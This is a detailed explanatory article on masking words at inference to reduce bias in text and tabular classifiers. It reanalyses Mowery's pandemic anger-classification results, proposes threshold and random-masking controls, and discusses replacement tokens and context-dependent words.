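Adding τ to every score has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold by τ. In the running example, masking "mandate" lowers the score of every sentence that contains the word, including the truly angry ones. A τ of 0.03 would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.47 and recover angry sentences that masking had pushed just below 0.5. The governor's announcement, at 0.45, would still count as calm.

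### Results on income, credit and reoffending

Ghili and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, none of which contains text. Each is a table with one row per person and one column per attribute:

- Adult Income has 48,842 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive feature is sex.
- German Credit has 1,000 people. The task is to predict who is a good credit risk, and the sensitive feature is age.
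- COMPAS has 5,915 people with criminal records, either African-American or white. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive feature is race.

The experiments used a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and a neural network with three hidden layers, and the results are averages over ten runs. In the table below, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of people in the two groups who get a positive prediction. Reversals are the percentage of same-group pairs whose order flips.

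| | Gap, feature used throughout | Gap, feature left out of training | Gap, feature masked after training | Reversals, left out | Reversals, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, linear | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adult Income, network | 17.3 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| German Credit, linear | 26 | 23 | 19 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| German Credit, network | 23 | 17 | 16 | 32.5 | 26.4 |
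| COMPAS, linear | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS, network | 35 | 25 | 22 | 9.5 | 7.6 |

Masking the feature after training gave a smaller gap than leaving it out in all six comparisons, but the difference was large only on Adult Income. On COMPAS, leaving race out achieved most of the reduction.

Masking the feature, rather than using it throughout, barely changed the linear classifier's accuracy, which fell from 82.5 to 82.3 percent on Adult Income, from 75 to 74 on German Credit and from 76.8 to 76.6 on COMPAS. The network's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 82.3 percent on Adult Income, rose from 72 to 73 on German Credit and fell from 76.7 to 74.0 on COMPAS. Leaving the feature out of training gave accuracies within a point of masking, except for the network on German Credit, where accuracy was only 69 percent.

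In the linear classifier, masking subtracts the same amount from everyone in a group, so it cannot change their order. Its zero reversals therefore follow from the third theorem and are not really an experimental finding. The network is not separable, and its reversals persisted, affecting more than a quarter of the pairs on German Credit.

It is also easy to shrink the gap in bad ways. A classifier that predicts a low income for everybody has no gap, and it is correct for 75.6 percent of the people in Adult Income. When Ghili and colleagues masked sex in the linear classifier, the share of women with a positive prediction rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent, and the share of men fell from 24.8 to 18.8 percent. In the network, the share of women also fell, from 9.3 to 9.1 percent, so the gap narrowed only because fewer men got a positive prediction.

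Masking several features at once, which is closer to masking a list of words, also worked. On Adult Income, masking both sex and race left a gap of 8.3 points between the sexes, compared with 17.0 when both were left out of training. Accuracy with masking was 82.4 percent.

### From tables to sentences

Some of this applies to text. Each word can act as a column whose value is "present" or "absent", and masking "mandate" everywhere sets its column to "absent" for every sentence. If the classifier learned a separate weight for "mandate" in training, masking the word removes that weight's effect. This is an advantage over deleting "mandate" from the training data, which can shift the weight onto "governor".

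The guarantees do not carry over, because modern text classifiers are not separable. The classifiers that Mowery masked are based on RoBERTa, a transformer. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer mixes information from the other tokens into that list. After the first layer, the numbers for "announced" depend partly on "mandate". Replacing "mandate" with "it" therefore changes how the classifier represents every other word in the sentence, and there is no fixed weight to subtract.

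When a word's effect depends on its context, masking can have effects that are impossible in a linear classifier. Next to "virus", "sick" means ill, but elsewhere it can be an insult. Hiding "virus" could therefore raise a sentence's anger score, even if the presence of "virus" usually raises that score.

Mowery's method also omits the third step, adjusting the threshold, because that would require labelled sentences. The masked words are listed because they go with anger or negative sentiment, so hiding them tends to lower the scores. Fewer sentences then pass the unchanged threshold, which may be one reason the masked classifier detected less anger than the annotators did.

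Tuning the threshold takes far fewer labelled sentences than retraining a network, so a team that can label a few hundred could restore the missing step. It might want a different target from Ghili and colleagues, however, because when anger is fairly rare, the classifier can still detect too little of it at the threshold with the highest accuracy. A team that wants to estimate what share of the public is angry should choose the threshold at which the classifier marks the same share of the labelled sample as angry as the annotators did.

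### Removing gender words before training

For a pretrained model such as BERT, "before training" can mean before pretraining, when the model learns general language patterns from a huge collection of text, or before fine-tuning, when a developer trains it further on labelled examples for one task. Deleting a word from the fine-tuning data does not remove what BERT learned about the word in pretraining.

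Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning seven pretrained BERT-family models to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Some training sets were unmodified, and others had gender terms removed. They used three lists of terms: five pairs of pronouns, 17 pairs that include family words, and 341 pairs covering every obvious gendered word they could collect. They measured bias as the counterfactual gap between all-male and all-female versions of each test review, on a scale from 0 to 1.

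Removing the gender terms had no considerable effect. All 21 classifiers fine-tuned without them still showed statistically significant bias. Ten had a smaller average absolute difference between the two versions in a pair than their counterparts trained on the unmodified reviews, nine had a larger one and two had the same. Six of the ten that improved were ALBERT models, a compact variant of BERT. In the large ALBERT model, the average over the 341 pairs fell from 0.0172 to 0.0114, while in the large BERT model it rose from 0.0082 to 0.0095.

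Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias probably comes from the pretrained models, because it varied much more with the choice of model than with how the training data was treated. Larger versions of the same model also tended to be more biased. The study's 63 classifiers include a third group, trained on both a male and a female version of every review. Of the 63, 57 were significantly biased, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female ones. The differences were tiny, and Jentzsch and Turan note that with so many reviews, even a small effect is significant.

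The study does not test omitted-variable bias directly, because it did not measure whether other words took over the role of the missing ones. It is evidence, though, against cleaning the fine-tuning data as a substitute for masking. Masking all the listed terms at inference would make the male and female versions of a review identical, so this measure of bias would drop to zero in every model. That drop would follow from the way the test works and would not show whether other signs of gender in a review affect the classifier.

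### What to put in the word's place

Masking a word requires choosing a replacement token. Mowery chose "it" as a neutral pronoun and used it again in 2022 for a comparison with masking. The word appears often in the training data of every English classifier, and it fits well where a noun stood alone. For example, "They hate hydroxychloroquine" becomes "They hate it", which keeps the sentiment. Elsewhere it fits badly or changes the meaning. "They left today" becomes "They left it", which is grammatical but means something different. If the list of masked words is long, a sentence may be reduced to repeated uses of "it" and an occasional verb.

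There are several alternatives:

- A mask symbol is a special token that models such as BERT learn in pretraining, when they practise guessing hidden words. It has no meaning of its own, but many classifiers never encounter it during fine-tuning.
- A placeholder such as IDENTITY preserves the information that a certain type of word was there. It can also pick up associations, and in one classifier IDENTITY acquired a toxicity score of its own.
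- Deletion adds nothing to the text but can break the grammar, as in "The governor announced the".
- Someone with access to the model's internals can leave the text as it is and block the other tokens from drawing information from the masked one. This is called changing the attention mask.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the most direct comparison in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They studied methods that explain a classifier by hiding words to find out which ones its prediction depends on. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each, on film-review sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using five different methods, and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference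 in accuracy came from the method.

The mask symbol and the attention mask did best. On sentiment, the better of the two beat the next best method by up to 2.4 percentage points with BERT and 4.7 with RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. With BERT, replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol.

Hase and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps with plausible words and averaged the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings. This approach produced the most natural text but, surprisingly, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Plausible words add information of their own, and when half or more of a sentence is missing, they can easily change its meaning.

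Hase and colleagues did not test "it" or named placeholders as replacements, and they removed random words, including those that express sentiment. Their results support using the mask symbol with BERT-style classifiers, but they don't show whether Mowery would have gotten better results with that symbol than with "it".

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A masked sentence is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the text the classifier was trained on. The score therefore changes after masking both because the word is missing and because the input is unusual for the classifier. In the linear example, only the missing word affects the score.

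Hase and colleagues explain the difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and then masks a word. The input is now just the mask symbol, whatever the word was. The symbol never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so those data don't determine its score, which depends instead on things like the network's random starting values. Two models that classify every real word the same way could therefore score the symbol differently.

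Pretraining gives BERT-style models some experience with the mask symbol, but not with inputs where many words are masked. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that pretraining usually hides only 12 or 15 percent of the tokens, and that a model is likely to forget what the symbol means during fine-tuning. Their remedy is to leave half of each fine-tuning batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Hase and colleagues used a similar remedy. It raised accuracy on sentences with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacement methods, but lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average. Both remedies require retraining, which masking at inference is supposed to avoid.

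Most large language models lack even this training, because they learn to predict the next token and never learn to fill gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, a diffusion language model, which learns to recover masked tokens at every position in a text. For such a model, the mask symbol comes to mean that there is no information at that position, and models that predict the next token have no equivalent symbol.

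Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unfamiliar masked sentences are to a next-token model. They used two versions of Google's small Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for sentiment and one instruction-tuned for general use. In 200 film-review sentences, they replaced the 10 to 50 percent of tokens that mattered most to the prediction. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model rated it less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three ways of deciding which tokens mattered most.

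| Replacement | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| New words from another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

The right-hand column is a strong argument against using special symbols to mask words in a general-purpose chatbot's input. Ordinary replacement words are far more normal input for the model, though they also have associations, as the fictional politicians' names did.

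The low figures for the fine-tuned model do not guarantee that it classifies odd sentences correctly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style, so the model may only have lost the ability to detect that a sentence is odd.

An odd input is a particular problem for debiasing if it pushes predictions in a consistent direction, as happens in image recognition. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out more and more patches of a picture shifted a standard image classifier's answers toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". If "it" or a mask symbol similarly pushes an emotion classifier toward "not angry", reported anger will fall even when the masked words were harmless. Masking random neutral words at the same rate would show how large this effect is. Mowery's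 2021 study did not include this control, so it is unclear how much of its results came from removing bias and how much from damaging the text.

It may be possible to correct the shift without retraining the classifier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and replace its output scores z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the prediction for a masked input matches the classifier's prediction for the full input as often as possible. This takes no human labels and only seconds of computing. They tested the correction on medical images, patient data and, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions. It often worked as well as retraining or better. The shift was worse when more of the input was missing, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking.

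For a classifier that only distinguishes angry from calm, the correction roughly amounts to rescaling the anger score and moving the threshold, so it resembles the step Mowery left out. But fitting it to sentences with the bias-prone words masked would undo the debiasing, because the correction would be fitted to match the classifier's original, biased predictions. To avoid this, a team would have to fit the correction to sentences with random neutral words masked, then apply it to sentences with the bias-prone words masked. Sridhar and colleagues did not test this use.

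## How much bias does masking remove, and at what cost?

Mowery's 2021 study tested masking on 9,169 Reddit sentences about the pandemic. Annotators found anger in 2,210 of them and no emotion in 5,841. They marked 199 as bias-prone for anger but only 15 for all other emotions combined, so the study measures bias only for anger.

Mowery masked the input of two classifiers, one for anger and one for negative sentiment. For the second, a sentence counted as negative if the annotators had found anger, disgust, sadness or fear in it. The words to mask came from contrastive clustering, which considered between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate tokens. These are the macro F1 scores:

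| Candidate tokens | Anger, all sentences | Anger, bias-prone | Negative, all sentences | Negative, bias-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0.672 | 0.292 | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| 1,000 | 0.646 | 0.436 | 0.670 | 0.464 |
| 2,000 | 0.650 | 0.446 | 0.669 | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 0.653 | 0.452 | 0.670 | 0.463 |
| 10,000 | 0.658 | 0.453 | 0.668 | 0.463 |

Averaged over the four settings, masking raised the score on bias-prone sentences by 0.155 for anger and 0.103 for negative sentiment. Across all sentences, it lowered the score by 0.020 for anger and 0.033 for negative sentiment.

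The first 1,000 candidates produced nearly all of the effect. For anger, a larger pool gave slightly better results on both sets of sentences. This is surprising, because masking more words should hide more of the evidence of real anger, and Mowery does not explain it. The word list came from the same collection of sentences as the test, so the figures may differ on new text.

### From F1 scores to sentences

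Because none of the bias-prone sentences is angry, macro F1 on them cannot exceed 0.5, and each score can be converted into a share of correct labels. If the classifier correctly labels a share q of them as not angry, precision for the "not angry" class is 1 and recall is q, which gives an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). F1 for anger is zero, so macro F1 is half of that:

M = q/(1 + q), so q = M/(1 − M)

The original score of 0.292 therefore means that the classifier judged 41 percent of the bias-prone sentences correctly (82 of 199). With the best masking, it scored 0.453, which means it judged 83 percent correctly (165 of 199). This improvement is much larger than 0.155 suggests, and far too large to be chance.

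The conversion assumes that every bias-prone sentence has the human label "not angry" and that macro F1 averages over exactly two classes. If both assumptions hold, each score should match a whole number of sentences out of 199. All five anger scores in the table do, but only one of the scores for negative sentiment does (0.464). Some of these sentences probably counted as negative because they were sad or fearful, so the conversion is only approximate for negative sentiment, where it gives a rise from about 56 to 86 percent.

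### What a loss of 0.020 hides

Masking lowers the overall score only slightly, but it makes the classifier miss many sentences that are really angry. Mowery reports the share of sentences labeled as angry in each topic, and multiplying these shares by the topic sizes gives the totals. The original classifier labeled about 4,087 sentences as angry and the masked one about 1,449, while the annotators labeled 2,210.

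If these totals and the F1 scores describe the same predictions, the number of correct flags can be calculated from them. Mowery does not specify which number of candidate tokens the topic figures are based on, so the masked column gives a range.

| | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Angry sentences found, of 2,210 | 1,790 (81%) | 790–830 (36–37%) |
| Other sentences wrongly flagged, of 6,959 | 2,290 (33%) | 620–660 (9%) |
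| Bias-prone sentences wrongly flagged, of 199 | 117 (59%) | 34–45 (17–23%) |

The original classifier found four out of five angry sentences, while the masked one found little more than one in three. Macro F1 barely changed because it gives equal weight to both classes. F1 for anger fell from about 0.57 to between 0.43 and 0.45, while F1 for "not angry" rose from about 0.77 to 0.86.

The last two rows show that masking eliminated 71 to 73 percent of all false alarms, but only 62 to 71 percent of those on bias-prone sentences. Masking may therefore not have worked mainly by removing bias, since that should have eliminated a larger share of false alarms on bias-prone sentences than on the rest.

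Masking a neutral word can weaken a correct prediction because the classifier may partly rely on that word. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, measured this in a BERT classifier for toxic comments. Inserting identity words at random places in harmless comments raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.06 on average. Masking the same words in toxic comments lowered it by 0.12, though the words occurred only 55 times in those comments.

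### Topic by topic

Mowery also compared the share of angry sentences with the annotators' figures for each of 20 topics and for the group with no discernible topic. This is closer to what a health ministry would want to know. The table below covers the no-topic group and six of the topics. All columns except the first are in percent.

| Sentences | Annotators | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
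| 6,729 (no topic) | 26.3 | 46.8 | 17.2 |
| 233 | 36.1 | 58.4 | 15.5 |
| 123 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 102 | 48.0 | 90.2 | 36.3 |
| 73 | 11.0 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| 65 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| 41 | 51.2 | 97.6 | 80.5 |

The original classifier overestimated anger in all 21 groups, by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Masking reduced the average error to 8.2 points and brought the estimate closer to the annotators' figure in every group except the one with 123 sentences.

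But most of the remaining errors are underestimates of anger. The masked classifier flagged fewer sentences as angry than the annotators did in 18 of the 21 groups, the same number in one and more in two. In the no-topic group, even if every sentence it flagged was angry, it found at most 65 percent of the angry ones (17.2/26.3). In the topic with 233 sentences, it flagged 36 and the annotators 84, so it missed more than half.

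Mowery acknowledges that the method often overcompensates, and suggests looking for ways to calibrate it.

Anger estimates fell from an average of 42.3 percent to 15.3 percent, a drop of 27 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds. The study's abstract misleadingly gives the reduction as 14.4 percent, which is the average number of percentage points by which the estimates moved closer to the annotators' figures. The 8.0 percent it gives for negative sentiment presumably also measures how much closer the estimates moved.

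### Would any cut in reported anger do as well?

None of the bias-prone sentences are angry, so a classifier that predicts less anger, whatever the reason, will score better on them. A classifier that never predicted anger would get a perfect score of 0.5, higher than any of the masked versions. To show that masking removes bias, a test has to compare it with other ways of making the classifier predict less anger.

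The crudest way to reduce bias is to erase anger labels at random. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) uses a baseline of this kind, Fairea, which overwrites more and more of a classifier's predictions with the majority class. The study excludes measures that cover only one class, because performance and fairness can both improve on them as the overwriting increases. The bias-prone set contains only one class, so a score on it has the same weakness.

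A more sensible way is to raise the original classifier's decision threshold until it flags as many sentences as the masked one, which means flagging the 1,449 of the 9,169 sentences with the highest anger scores. Mowery did not publish the scores, but we can make a rough estimate if we assume that scores for angry and other sentences follow bell curves of equal width. The original classifier's recall of 81 percent and false-alarm rate of 33 percent then imply that the centres of the curves are 1.32 standard deviations apart. With the higher threshold, the classifier would find about 44 percent of the angry sentences and wrongly flag about 7 percent of the others. It would wrongly flag about 21 percent of the bias-prone sentences if their scores follow a curve of the same width.

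| | Macro F1, all sentences | Macro F1, bias-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Masked classifier | 0.65–0.66 | 0.44–0.45 |
| Anger labels erased at random (calculated) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Threshold raised (estimated) | 0.70 | 0.44 |

All three ways of reporting less anger do about equally well on the bias-prone sentences. On the full set, masking does better than random erasure, so it tends to remove wrong labels more often than right ones. But it probably does worse than raising the threshold. The last row is inconclusive because it depends on the assumed curves, but it shows that the gain of 0.155 is about what a general shift would produce.

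The anger classifier may also need a general correction because its training data had no label for "no emotion". In *TweetEval* (2020), Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues trained the emotion model on 3,257 tweets, each labeled anger, joy, sadness or optimism. Nearly two-thirds of Mowery's sentences had no emotion. If Mowery used the model's top label, each of these sentences had to receive one of the four emotions, and many would have received anger whatever words they contained. Masking could then change the label of a sentence with no emotion from "anger" to "joy", and the test would count this as a success.

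The sentiment model does have a neutral label, and masking improved it less. This fits the idea that part of the excess anger came from the lack of a neutral label. Another explanation, from Mowery, is that negative sentiment covers several emotions, so its training data spans a wider range of topics and topic words are less misleading.

### The missing controls

Adjusting the threshold has accounted for much of the apparent benefit of other debiasing methods. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied each class's score by a constant, which for two classes amounts to moving the threshold. They tested this on online comments labeled for toxicity and grouped by the identities mentioned. An ordinary model was 54.5 percent accurate on its worst group. Group DRO, which retrains the model to do better on its worst group, reached 67.7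 percent. The ordinary model with rescaled scores reached 65.5 percent, so rescaling alone delivered 11 of the 13 points. When Seo and Han rescaled both models, Group DRO still led by 3.3 points, which is a better measure of what retraining achieved than the original 13-point gain.

Adjusting the classification threshold is a practical alternative to masking as well as a control. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to values such as security. The classifier undercounted mentions by 39 percent at the default threshold of 0.5 and overcounted them by 28 percent with thresholds tuned for macro F1. They then set each value's threshold so that the classifier applied the label as often as annotators had in a separate sample. This brought the total within 1 percent, and 50 annotated documents were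 enough to get within about 4 percent.

With the same thresholds, the totals for individual languages were much worse, off by 16.5 percent on average and by up to 45 percent. A single threshold cannot correct errors that differ from group to group. Masking could in principle correct them, because "mandate" misleads a classifier more often in discussions of mandates than elsewhere. A fair test should therefore check whether masking improves comparisons between topics as well as the overall level.

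A second control is to mask random neutral words at the same rate. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) used a similar control to study the effect of hiding misleading tokens during pretraining. One version of the training left the misleading tokens visible, and another left random tokens visible instead. Both hid the same number of tokens on average, so any difference in the results had to come from which tokens were hidden.

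A random-word control for Mowery's method should mask words that are about as frequent as the masked ones but are not on the list. The 1,000-token setting would suit this control better, because a list of 10,000 candidates could include most neutral words and might leave few to choose from. Another option is to use the annotators' token labels to mask the typical targets of emotion separately from the irrelevant or ambiguous tokens. This would show which set produces the gain. If masking the irrelevant tokens reduced false alarms just as much, bias toward controversial words would not explain the reduction.

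A third option is a measure that a uniform shift in scores cannot improve. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes several, based on how a classifier ranks examples. One, BPSN AUC, compares positive examples from the general data with negative examples from the group of interest. Applied here, it would be the chance that a random angry sentence gets a higher anger score than a random bias-prone one. Lowering every score equally would not change this chance, so an increase after masking would be evidence that the classifier had become better at telling the two apart.

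Mowery reports none of these controls in the 2021 study, or in the 2022 study, where masking with a hand-made list gave a smaller gain. Nobody else appears to have run them on contrastive clustering. The threshold control would be the easiest to run, since it needs only the classifier's scores and the existing labels.

### What the topic results establish

The first of Mowery's two answers to the objection is that masking also helped on sentences chosen in another way. Each sentence received a bias propensity score based on the hand labels of its tokens, and the sets chosen by this score can include angry sentences. On the 375 sentences that scored at least 0.3, macro F1 for anger rose from 0.526 to between 0.586 and 0.629. A classifier that never reported anger could not exceed 0.5, so masking did more than stop the classifier from reporting it. But a higher threshold for reporting anger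 could also improve these results if the original classifier flagged too many of the sentences as angry. On the broadest set, the 3,324 sentences that scored at least 0.1, masking left the average macro F1 for anger unchanged and lowered the average for negative sentiment by 0.061.

Masking also brought the estimates closer to the annotators' figures in all but one of the 21 groups. This is a good reason to prefer the masked output to the original for estimating the level of anger, if those are the only two options. It is much weaker evidence that masking removed bias, because the original estimates were all too high, often about double the annotators' figures, and almost any large reduction would have brought them closer.

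Random erasure would also meet this low standard. Reducing every original estimate by the same proportion, so that the total matched the masked classifier's, would have brought 20 of the 21 estimates closer, with the same topic as the exception. The average error would have been 6.1 points, compared with 8.2 for masking. Halving the estimates would have reduced the error to 4.2 points, though nobody could have known to halve them without labeled sentences.

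Removing bias toward particular subjects should bring the order of the topics closer to the annotators', whereas a proportional cut leaves it unchanged. Masking did not improve the order. The rank correlation with the annotators' figures (1 means identical order) was 0.86 for the original classifier and 0.80 for the masked one, though the difference may be chance because most of the topics are small.

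The topic with 73 sentences is the most favourable case for masking. The original classifier predicted six times as much anger there as the annotators found, which suggests that some word typical of the topic was skewing its predictions. Masking lowered the estimate from 65.8 to 20.5 percent, the largest improvement for any topic. The proportional cut would have lowered it almost as far, to 23.3 percent. Even after masking, the classifier predicted more anger in this topic than in the one with 233 sentences (20.5 against 15.5 percent), although the annotators had found less (11 against 36 percent).

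## Why does masking fail when a word's role depends on context?

Contrastive clustering gives each token a single score, which determines whether the token becomes "it" in every sentence. A hand-made list also treats a word the same way everywhere. But a word can be neutral in one sentence and express anger in another, so either choice will be wrong in some sentences. If people use a word neutrally in 70 sentences and angrily in 30, masking it hides evidence of anger in the 30, while leaving it in exposes the classifier to bias in the other 70, so any list will make at least 30 mistakes on this word.

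Mowery concedes in the 2022 study that masking ignores the context of words. The 2021 test of the word list could not have revealed this problem, because the annotators labelled each token as a whole, not each use of it. They put ambiguous tokens among the distractors, so masking counted as correct for many words whose role varies.

### A word with two senses

In "My mother tested positive on Monday", "positive" indicates an infection, while in "My mother stayed positive all week" it describes a good mood. A sentiment classifier may treat the word as favourable in both and mistake the infection for good news. Masking turns the first sentence into "My mother tested it on Monday", which removes the misleading cue but also the test result. It turns the second into "My mother stayed it all week", which removes the only favourable word. "Negative" causes the opposite problem because it is good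 news in a test result but a criticism when it describes a colleague.

The smoothing step in contrastive clustering does not help here. FastText gives each word one vector, which blends all its uses, so "positive" has the same neighbours whichever sense the writer meant.

### A neutral word that becomes an insult

Mowery's annotators counted "virus" as a typical target of emotion, and in "The virus spreads indoors" the word expresses no emotion itself. But it is the only insulting word in "Lobbyists are a virus", so after masking, the classifier receives "Lobbyists are a it", which contains no sign of hostility.

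Sometimes the context that determines a word's role lies outside the sentence. References to death and destruction usually accompany negative sentiment, but Mowery points out that they can be favourable when people discuss murder mysteries or video games. "Everyone dies in the end" could come from a delighted reader or a frightened patient. A program that processes one sentence at a time cannot distinguish these cases, with or without masking.

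### A neutral word that its neighbours need

"Infections fell by half" is good news and "Donations fell by half" is bad news. Neither noun expresses a feeling, so a list could reasonably include both. Masking then turns both sentences into "It fell by half". A classifier must give identical inputs identical scores, so it will get at least one of them wrong, however good it is. (A separable classifier never combines words in this way, so it has no such ability to lose.)

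*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from another task, predicting a person's profession from a biography. The example sentence is "He is a congressman and he is good at singing". If a debiasing method hides "congressman" because the word is a clue to gender, the classifier may wrongly label the man a singer based on the true statement that he is good at singing.

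It is unknown how many angry sentences Mowery's masked classifier missed because insults were hidden, how many because context was lost, and how many because scores fell generally.

### Masking phrases instead of words

Mowery suggests masking sequences of tokens, so that the choice of what to mask takes in more context. This would solve some cases. For example, the list could include "tested positive" instead of "positive", which would leave "stayed positive" untouched. With a list of exceptions, the program could leave "are a virus" in the text and mask "virus" everywhere else.

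The first obstacle is that phrases are much rarer than words. Ten thousand tokens can form 100 million ordered pairs, and most pairs that appear in 10,000 sentences will appear only a few times. If a phrase appears in four sentences and all four belong to one topic, the lower bound that contrastive clustering uses is 0.40. If only three do, the bound drops to 0.22. One mislabelled sentence could therefore decide whether the phrase goes on the list. A larger collection would help, and unlabelled posts are easy to collect, but a team would need far more than Mowery gathered.

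Related words can also be far apart in a sentence. "The test I took on Friday finally came back positive" uses the medical sense of "positive" without the phrase "tested positive". Tests that swap identity words face the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church". Replacing only "Christ" puts a statue of Vishnu in a church, and replacing only "church" puts Christ in a temple. Lohia changes such words together, using a table of matching terms and a parser to find which words belong to the same clause. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead prompts a language model to change other words as well so that the sentence still makes sense. Both methods rewrite sentences for testing, but a masking program would need similar help to connect "test"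 and "positive" when they are far apart.

Masking phrases instead of single words does not help when the meaning of nearby words depends on the masked word. Masking "infections fell" hides even more than masking "infections". And no phrase within "Everyone dies in the end" shows whether the sentence is about a novel.

### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

Garg, Perot and colleagues measured some of these effects in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). They trained neural networks to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments, meaning those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. In one version, they replaced 35 identity words, including "gay" and "Muslim", with the placeholder IDENTITY.

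They replaced the words with a placeholder during training as well as in use, so this was not masking at inference alone. The network had already seen the placeholder in training, but it could also have learned to rely on other words in place of the hidden ones.

On short non-toxic comments from another forum, the counterfactual gap for the listed words necessarily fell from 0.140 to 0, because they all became the same symbol. The gap for identity words not on the list barely moved, from 0.091 to 0.090, so the network had not learned anything general about identity words.

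Overall performance did not suffer. The AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every version, but few test comments need to mention an identity group for that figure to hold. Among comments that do mention one, the results were mixed. Garg and colleagues compared two rates between groups:

- The true negative rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier leaves unflagged. The average difference between two identity words shrank from 0.084 to 0.039.
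- The true positive rate is another name for recall. Here the average difference grew from 0.082 to 0.114.

Replacing identity words therefore made the treatment of harmless comments more equal across groups, but it made protection from abuse less equal. This is probably because abuse of some groups relies on the identity word itself, while abuse of others includes separate insults that remain after the replacement.

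Scores for individual sentences reveal another problem:

| Sentence | Original classifier | With IDENTITY |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian (not on the list) | 0.04 | 0.16 |

All five sentences are harmless. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the original classifier flags one of them and the version with IDENTITY flags four. The placeholder on its own scores 0.54 because it reflects the average context of the 35 words in the training comments. The classifier now treats the four listed groups equally, but it does so by treating three of them worse than before.

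These are selected examples, and on real comments that mention identity groups, the version with IDENTITY was better than the original at recognising harmless ones. The classifiers are also old, and a difference as large as 0.98 against 0.02 may no longer be typical. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services with similar sentences and found average toxicity scores of 0.31 for "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" and 0.25 for "Being Straight is fun".

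### When equal scores are wrong

The counterfactual gap rests on the assumption that swapping one identity word for another should not change the score. That holds for "Some people are gay" but not for "That's so gay", because people use it as an insult and don't use "That's so straight" that way. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for two sentences that differ only in the identity word but deserve different labels. Stereotypes also produce such pairs, because an accusation that draws on an old prejudice against one group may just be puzzling when made about another.

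A placeholder forces both comments in every pair to the same score, even when the pair is asymmetric and the scores should differ. On toxic comments the original gap was 0.241, and with IDENTITY it was again 0. Part of the original gap was bias and part was a correct distinction, and the placeholder removed both. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrate on non-toxic comments, where they expect fewer asymmetric pairs. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks one vulnerable group, most substitutions will make it harmless, so asymmetric pairs are more likely to start from a toxic comment. One exception is "black power", which becomes a racist slogan when "white" replaces "black".

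The researchers also examined the errors of a related network, which they had trained to give nearly the same score whatever the identity word. This network missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the particular group mattered. The network caught only 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for the version with IDENTITY, but it has even less information about which group a comment mentions.

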